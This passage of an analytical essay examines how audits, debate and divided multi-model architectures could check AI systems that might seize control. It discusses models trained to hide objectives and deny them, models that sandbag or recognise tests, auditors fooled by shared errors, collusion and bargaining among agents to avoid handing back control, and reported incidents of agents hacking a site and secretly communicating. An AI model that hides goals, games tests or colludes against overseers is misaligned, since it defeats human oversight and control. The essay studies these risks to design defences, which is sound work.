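The best evidence on whether these tools can find bad intentions comes from auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a known problem and another group tries to discover it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed would score well with the automated graders used in training, and to keep quiet about this. The model had many odd habits, such as putting chocolate into recipes. Three of four teams found the hidden objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). The team that failed could only talk to the model, without access to its weights or training data. In a later game, auditors who could only talk to the models could not tell which ones were deliberately underperforming.

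Human teams can play a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) replaced them with AI auditors, which solved the same game 13 percent of the time, or 42 percent when the researchers pooled the findings of many runs. Both the human teams and the AI auditors partly relied on searching the training data, which an outside inspector may not have. Without that data, AI auditors succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with natural language autoencoders and less than 3 percent of the time with other tools.

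AuditBench is a much broader test. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers then trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model 16 times with each set of tools and had ten guesses at its hidden behaviour.

With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The best tool used another AI to write many varied openings for the model to continue, and raised this to 58 percent without looking inside the model. Tools that examined activations raised success on the easier models from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with tougher training against confession, they did slightly worse than plain conversation, partly because noisy output led the investigator to follow false leads. The average success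 rate across all tools on the hardest group was 22.2 percent.

The training against confession hid the behaviours without removing them. A developer who kept retraining a model until it passed an audit could accidentally hide behaviours in the same way. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested methods meant to make models forget dangerous knowledge about hacking. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and examining the models' neurons helped to show how.

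Some results look much better. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers planted objectives such as promoting a fictional dessert, and a feature naming the objective ranked first in all six runs. But they ranked features by comparing prompts that triggered the objective with prompts that didn't, so they already knew where to look. As *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out, a real auditor doesn't know where to look, and can at best check the tool's most confident answers first.

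Real bad intentions could be easier or harder to find than planted ones. Planting an intention changes a small and fairly readable part of a model, while one that developed gradually in training could be more diffuse. On the other hand, nobody would have deliberately trained the model to hide it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) treats the question as unsettled.

### When the model recognises the test

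Developers test models in invented situations, and models increasingly recognise these as tests. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test gives little evidence of what it would do with real power. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses this problem and whether test results carry over to ordinary use.

Reading a model's internals has a clear advantage over watching its behaviour when the model believes it is being tested but doesn't say so. Anthropic found signs of this unspoken awareness in 16 percent of runs of a test about destructive actions, on 26 percent of the problems in a popular coding test, and in less than 1 percent of real conversations. These percentages may be off because nobody can directly observe what a model believes. But the signs became rarer when researchers made the tests more realistic, as expected if they track test awareness. Inspectors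 could use them to discard tests that the model had recognized as tests.

A model might also treat its inspectors differently from everyone else. AuditBench included models that gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and behaved normally with other people. None of the tools that examined activations helped find this behavior. The investigator usually found it by making the model write the user's side of a conversation, because the model kept inventing users who worked for Anthropic.

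### How good would an audit have to be?

Say that parliament, like the ally facing ruinous exploitation, stands to gain 10 from a restrained system and to lose 1,000 to one that keeps everything it is given. Its trust threshold is then about 0.990. Suppose parliament starts with even odds and orders an audit that passes 95 percent of safe models and 5 percent of unsafe ones. If the model passes, parliament's trust becomes

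(0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.95.

That is too low, even though the audit catches 19 of every 20 unsafe models. The table compares this audit with alternatives, all starting from even odds. The last two rows use the success rates from AuditBench and assume that 95 percent of safe models would pass.

| Audit | Safe models that pass | Unsafe models that pass | Trust after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
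| One good audit | 95% | 5% | 0.950 |
| Two independent audits | 90.25% | 0.25% | 0.997 |
| Two audits with a shared blind spot | 90.25% | 4% | 0.957 |
| Best tool in AuditBench | 95% | 42% | 0.69 |
| Average tool on AuditBench's hardest models | 95% | 78% | 0.55 |

Two independent audits are enough to reach parliament's threshold. In the third row, each audit is as accurate as before, but 4 percent of unsafe models have a flaw that neither can detect. A third audit that also missed these flaws would lower trust slightly, to 0.955, because it would wrongly fail more safe models while the flawed ones still passed. For two audits to reach the threshold, no more than about 0.9 percent of unsafe models could pass both.

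The last two rows are rough. AuditBench contained no clean models, so it can't show how often its tools would raise false alarms, and its investigator was a small model. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) later trained an auditor of the same size to match a much larger one. Under their first scoring methods, it learned to invent alarming findings. After they changed the scoring and added harmless models to the training, it scored above 99 percent on their measure of avoiding false alarms. Even so, present audits are probably much closer to the bottom of the table than the top.

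If Parliament started out thinking the system 90 percent likely to be safe, instead of starting from even odds, the single good audit would raise its trust to 99.4 percent. Parliament could also risk less. If it handed over one port, and the worst loss were 20, the threshold would be 2/3, and a pass from AuditBench's best tool would just suffice. Present audits may therefore justify small, reversible grants of power long before they justify large ones.

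Independence is also hard to achieve. The describing and rebuilding halves of a natural language autoencoder begin as copies of the model they examine, and an activation oracle is a retrained copy of that model. Two audit firms using such tools would share whatever faults the copies inherited. The firms might also depend on AI to read the evidence. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes METR's investigation of a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, some of them millions of words or word fragments long. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis of the evidence, had to ask OpenAI several times for more capacity, and still doubted whether its AI had reported the truth.

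### An inspector's view and an embassy's

Any embassy in Washington could follow American politics in the newspapers, but only people whom a developer admits can examine a private model's weights. The developer has good reason to admit few, because anyone with a copy could misuse it, so the public would have to trust a handful of inspectors. Most of the new evidence on neurons comes from open models. Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of weights, but outsiders don't know whether those results hold for the leading companies' private designs.

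An embassy also knew that the Congress it was watching was the one that would vote, but an AI inspector may examine one model while the developer runs another. The inspector can compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the audited weights, a short number that changes if any weight changes. A secure chip in the data centre could then report the fingerprint of whatever model it loads. Inspectors could also rerun the audited model on a random sample of the system's recorded inputs and check that the answers match. These methods fail if somebody tampers with the chip or runs a second model on undeclared computers.

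Inspectors who have the right weights also need to check the system's instructions, memory and access to other programs, because these can change the model's behaviour. Some of AuditBench's models showed their hidden behaviour when the researchers told them to act as "PRISM-4", a fictitious AI. An inspector who tested the weights without that instruction might have found nothing. Small changes to the weights don't necessarily prevent inspection, since the tool that found the secret words was built for the original models but still worked on the altered copies.

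In some ways an inspector is better placed than a diplomat, because an inspector can put a copied model through the same crisis a thousand times with small variations, which nobody could do with a senator. But the inspector can find only a plan that already exists. A system with no plan to keep the ports today might form one when it detects that nobody can switch it off, which is Patell and Guest's type-shift problem again. Each new model would also need a new audit.

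Germany could see the invasion of Iraq coming but could not prevent it. FairBot is safer than Germany was because it reads the other program's code before deciding whether to cooperate, and can still defect after reading it. Parliament has that advantage only if it inspects the AI system before giving it control of the power stations, or keeps a way to take control back.

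## Could an AI made of many parts check itself?

Parliament could also protect itself by never letting one AI control the ports alone. Engineers could have one model, the planner, propose how to run them and another, the auditor, check each plan for harm. A third, the keyholder, would hold the passwords and act only if the other two agreed. A plan to keep control of the ports would then need all three models. How much this protects parliament depends on how separate the models really are, and the best-known advice on keeping such parts separate is about governments.

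James Madison, one of the main drafters of the American constitution, wrote *The Federalist Papers No. 51* in February 1788 to persuade New Yorkers to ratify it. He argued that outside safeguards had proved inadequate, so the constitution had to arrange the branches of government to keep each other in place. Officials in each branch needed legal means to resist the others and a personal reason to use them. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. He also thought that if judges depended on the legislature for their salaries, their independence in everything else would be "merely nominal".

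Training can make one AI model dependent on another, much as a salary can make one official dependent on another. If the planner's ratings help to train the auditor, the auditor may learn to approve whatever earns it high ratings. The table applies Madison's principle to AI and adds a requirement about information.

| What a separate part needs | American example | In an AI system | A sham version |
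|---|---|---|---|
| Its own aims or origin | Senators answer to their own voters | Different developers, training data or goals | Two copies of a model with different job titles |
| Its own information | Congressional hearings | Direct access to records of what happened | The planner writes the auditor's reports |
| Power to block | A Senate vote | A password that the action requires | The auditor can only send warnings |
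| Protection from the others | Judges whom the president can't dismiss | No part can retrain or reconfigure another | The planner controls the auditor's computers |

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) draws lessons about veto power from controls on nuclear materials, ethics boards for research on people, and export licences. It concludes that a veto must be binding and apply at the moment of decision. Recommendations and voluntary guidelines consistently failed to restrain people with a strong motive to ignore them.

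### Dividing the work

Some recent designs try to meet all four requirements. In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), language models only propose actions. A conventional program then decides whether written policies allow them, and no action runs until another part issues permission. The language models can't edit the policies, which one person drafts and two others have to sign.

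Nobody can flatter or persuade a program that follows fixed rules, and it shares no training with the models it checks. But it can apply only the rules somebody thought to write, and it depends on accurate inputs. If the planner can falsify the record of who controls a port, the program will approve a plan it should have blocked. The paper acknowledges that the separation is worthless if the parts can collude to get around the policies.

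*AgentCity* (2026) divides the work differently. AI agents write the rules, ordinary software carries them out, and humans judge what happened. Each branch also sees different information. The agents see performance data but not the software's internal state, for example, while the judges see the audit trail. The judges can't give orders to the other branches. Separating information makes a conspiracy harder to organise, but it can also keep an honest part from noticing one.

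In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned whether anyone needs a single powerful agent. His alternative, comprehensive AI services, is a large collection of AI systems that each do a limited job, such as translating, designing engines or testing other systems. Together they could do anything a superintelligent agent could, including developing new services, but none would need to pursue its own goals in the wider world. He points out that a translation system may learn a great deal about chemistry, history and human motives and still only translate text.

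A common objection was that very capable systems would collude instead of checking each other. Drexler answers that collusion is fragile. It is easiest among a few similar systems that deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do. It is much harder among many different systems if any one of them can expose it and none keeps any memory between problems. Ordinary engineering already favours most of the conditions that make collusion hard, because people who want a reliable answer will ask several systems to propose one and several others to criticise it.

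Having several critics adds little protection if they all decide alike, and the same is true of vetoes. Drexler's argument therefore depends on diversity among the critics, but another part of his book suggests why that may be scarce. He notes that a fleet of self-driving cars can pool its experience, so all the cars learn faster and share the cost of training. That favours a million copies of one good model over a million different models. AI companies have since largely taken this approach, selling one general model that can translate, write software or audit accounts.

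Drexler also grants that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents, and that services that work closely together might start to behave like a single agent. For example, the systems that schedule ships, guard the docks and supply the power could end up defending their joint control of a port even if nobody gave any of them that aim.

### Two models and a judge

Developers can give two models something like Madison's personal motives by rewarding each only when the other loses. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed this for questions too hard for people to judge unaided. Two models each give an answer and then take turns making short statements, and a human decides which gave the most true and useful information. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and they said only experiments could settle whether it is.

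One of their examples shows how a weak judge might be enough. A model called Alice gives a total for the prime numbers up to a million. The judge can't count them all but can check whether a single number is prime. Alice has to give a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, points to it. They then split that half in the same way. Since 2²⁰ is just over a million, about twenty rounds leave the judge with one number to check.

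Irving and colleagues showed that ideal debaters could settle any question in PSPACE this way, with only a manageable amount of work for the judge. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with limited memory but perhaps an enormous amount of time. In their first experiment, which was much simpler, a basic program had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Letting two debaters choose the pixels raised its accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent.

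The original theory allowed the honest debater an unrealistic amount of computing. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed debates that the honest side can win with a feasible amount of computing, even against a dishonest side that uses vastly more. A dishonest debater might still hide an error in an argument so complicated that its opponent can't find it. In 2025, theorists proposed prover-estimator debate to reduce that risk.

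Experiments have given mixed results. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved programming or logic problems, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. In the three pairings that improved, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked its claims instead of just summarising them.

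Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, also tested human judges, with 507 participants across five experiments. The questions were about little-known scientific and technical developments. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, whereas hearing from a single model that argued for one answer did not help. But people had only two answers to choose from, and even after reading a debate they were wrong more than four times in ten.

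Debate helped AI judges less reliably. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent, though the drop was not statistically significant. Carro and colleagues also let panels of AI judges discuss their verdicts. In panels of identical judges, a judge in the minority switched to the majority's answer more often when it was right than when it was wrong. The pattern reversed in mixed panels, which is some evidence for Drexler's view that diversity matters.

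Rivalry may not be the best arrangement for a weak judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) found that the weakest AI judges did 6.3 percent better on average when the two models worked through their disagreement together instead of arguing, while stronger judges did slightly worse. This is awkward for a separation of powers, because the overseers who most need help would be relying on an agreement the models reached between themselves.

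Developers can also use debate during training. According to Carro and colleagues, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) provides the first evidence that this training makes models less likely to game the AI that grades them. They also cite a study in which the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

All of this research is about getting correct answers, and a promise of restraint is a harder case. If Alice lies about a plan for the ports, Bob has a reason to expose the lie because that wins him the debate. But if both models would prefer AI systems to keep the ports, Bob may care more about that than about winning. Copies of one model are especially likely to share such a preference. A debate also can't block a plan unless somebody has to act on the verdict. Irving and colleagues note that developers could stop holding debates after training and just use the models' answers,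 in which case nobody would be arguing with the system while it ran the ports.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Parliament could buy the planner from one company and the auditor from its fiercest competitor. The competitor would have the kind of personal motive Madison wanted, since exposing a rival's faulty product might win it the contract. But the auditor itself might not share that motive, and might have been trained on much of the same text as the planner.

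*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, against 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, tested mostly on ten-option questions, the figure was 42 percent against 13 percent. Other things being equal, two models from the same company agreed on their errors only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies. Using models from different companies would therefore remove little of the overlap. More accurate models also agreed on their errors more often, even when different companies had built them.

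Some of this overlap may come from errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong, two good models that both give the correct answer will appear to make the same mistake. This would have the largest effect on the results of the most accurate models, because they make fewer real errors.

Still, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found a similar pattern with a different measure. Among 130 models, the mistakes of models from different developers became more alike as the models became more capable. In another test, nine AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71 percent correct and a larger Llama model 67 percent correct, although on a multiple-choice version the Qwen model scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent.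 An auditor capable enough to follow the planner's reasoning may therefore be too similar to the planner to find its mistakes.

Shared errors also spoil voting. If every pair of votes has a correlation of ρ, then n votes are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. A correlation of 0.44 is enough to reduce nine votes to two, and *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a paper on panels of AI judges entitled *Nine judges, two effective votes*. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly, while the best single model managed 90.5 percent. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, so a wrong majority nearly always faced a dissenter. A veto would make use of that dissent, whereas a majority vote ignores it. The price is that mistaken dissenters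 could block things too.

The calculation used earlier for correlated vetoes shows what shared errors would mean for the ports. Suppose that each of three models would approve a harmful plan 10 percent of the time, and that all three must approve it. If they act as one with probability c and otherwise decide independently, the plan passes with probability

c × 0.1 + (1 − c) × 0.001.

Kim and colleagues found 60 percent agreement, which is what would result if models acted as a single model 40 percent of the time and otherwise each chose at random among three wrong answers. Applying that 40 percent to rival developers' models is only a guess, because choosing the same wrong answer in a test is different from approving the same harmful plan. The 95 percent for copies is purely illustrative.

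| The three models | Act as one | Harmful plan passes |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0% | 0.1% |
| From rival developers | 40% | 4.1% |
| Copies of one model | 95% | 9.5% |

Three copies are barely better than a single model, which would approve the plan 10 percent of the time. Rival models do better but are still far from independent. If parliament expects somebody to eventually propose a harmful plan, and needs to be 99 percent sure of restraint, the three models must behave like a single model no more than about 9 percent of the time. Adding more models would hardly help, but replacing one with a human official or a simple rule-checking program might, because both probably fail in different ways from language models.

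### When agents work together

A system of many parts can also appear without anyone designing it. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that very general abilities might first emerge from networks of narrower agents that hire each other. An agent that needs a financial report could have others search the news, read company filings and analyse the figures, so the group could do work that none could do alone. People might not notice when such a network became as capable as one very powerful AI.

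Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind think a network of agents may be easier to govern than a single model, because people can regulate the messages and payments between agents. They propose a controlled market with four layers of protection: the market's own rules, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. For example, an agent that runs code could reach one that handles private data only through a slow, monitored gateway. Agents doing risky work would put up a bond and lose it if they misbehaved, and automatic circuit breakers would slow or halt the market if activity surged. The researchers expect the layers to be robust together only if they mostly fail for unrelated reasons.

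In August, METR (2026) reported that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to communicate and that many had acted together. A separation of powers therefore has to withstand agents that look for ways around it. Blocking their messages might not be enough. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high without communicating, just by watching the market.

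Agents with different aims can also make deals. Suppose the AI that runs the ports wants to move as much cargo as possible, and the one that runs the power stations wants steady demand for electricity. Both might do better by agreeing not to hand any control back to Parliament than by reporting each other's misconduct, as Parliament might hope. The United States, Britain and Australia had different interests in 2021 and still struck a submarine deal at France's expense.

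Such bargains may be easier for programs than for governments. If programs can read each other's code and prove what it will do, they can cooperate as two FairBots would, without trusting each other. Making the parts transparent to one another could therefore help them conspire as well as check each other. Drexler's remedy, which is to give systems no memory, would make bargains harder to keep, but a system can't run a port for long without remembering its earlier actions.

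### The price of separation

Every check takes time, and a fault at a power station may need a response in less than a second, before an auditor could finish reading the plan. Parliament would probably have to let the planner act alone in emergencies but stop it from deciding what counts as one. Trump's tariffs show how far a leader can stretch emergency powers.

Checks also block harmless plans. If each of three models refuses 5 percent of harmless plans, and they err independently, only 86 percent of those plans win approval from all three. With ten models, only 60 percent would win approval from all ten. Requiring two approvals out of three would let 99 percent through, but it would also raise the chance that independent models pass a harmful plan from 0.1 to 2.8 percent.

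*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses a similar choice for AI chips with built-in rules that several parties would have to approve. If all of them must agree, any one can halt the whole industry. The paper suggests this could be desirable, because advanced AI affects everyone, and would be more practical if the veto covered AI research but not AI already in critical use. It also proposes a basic set of fallback rules for when the parties can't agree on new ones.

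Parliament needs a fallback for the ports too, and the safest one is to return control to people whenever the models disagree. Even more importantly, no model should have a vote on whether to hand a port back. If returning a port required the approval of all three, any one of them could block it, so dividing the system would make its promise to give ports back easier to break.

Competition could push companies to drop the checks even if they worked. Tomašev and colleagues warn that safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so customers may prefer agents without them. They suggest safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more, but admit that costs and risks are often hard to estimate in advance. A port company that merged its planner with its auditor would look more efficient every year until something went wrong. Cheaper checks would ease this pressure. Elasky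 and colleagues found that a single independent criticism gave the judge most of the benefit of a full debate.

### Is the division real?

Outsiders might struggle to distinguish a divided system from one model with several names. Comparing fingerprints of the weights wouldn't resolve this, because even slight retraining gives a copy a new fingerprint. Company names can also mislead. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, though they knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

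Comparing the models' mistakes directly would be more informative. Goel and colleagues' measure needs only the models' answers and, ideally, their probabilities, so outsiders could use it without seeing the weights. It is zero when two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would, and rises as more of their mistakes coincide. But two models that disagree about exam questions might still agree about keeping the ports.

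Inspectors could also test the auditor's veto by slipping a harmful plan into the system and seeing whether the auditor blocks it. They could then try to get around the refusal by asking another copy, editing the rules or using a spare password. A model that recognised the test might behave unusually well, but the password controls would work the same way regardless, so testing them would still be useful.

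Inspectors need the developer's cooperation for most of this, and the developer may not know the answer itself. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI didn't know that its agents were attacking the site. It then asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, to examine only one week in July, when many of the key steps took place. A company that doesn't know what its agents are doing can't assure parliament that they are working separately. A developer could also leave out something important by choosing which dates outsiders examine.

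The developer can also undo the division after the inspectors leave. Amending the American constitution normally takes two-thirds of each house of Congress and three-quarters of the states, but a few engineers at an AI company might be able to retrain or reconnect every part of a system in an afternoon. The AAM/5C design requires two human signatures, but this helps only if the signatories don't answer to the same boss, so parliament would be wise to insist on appointing one of them.
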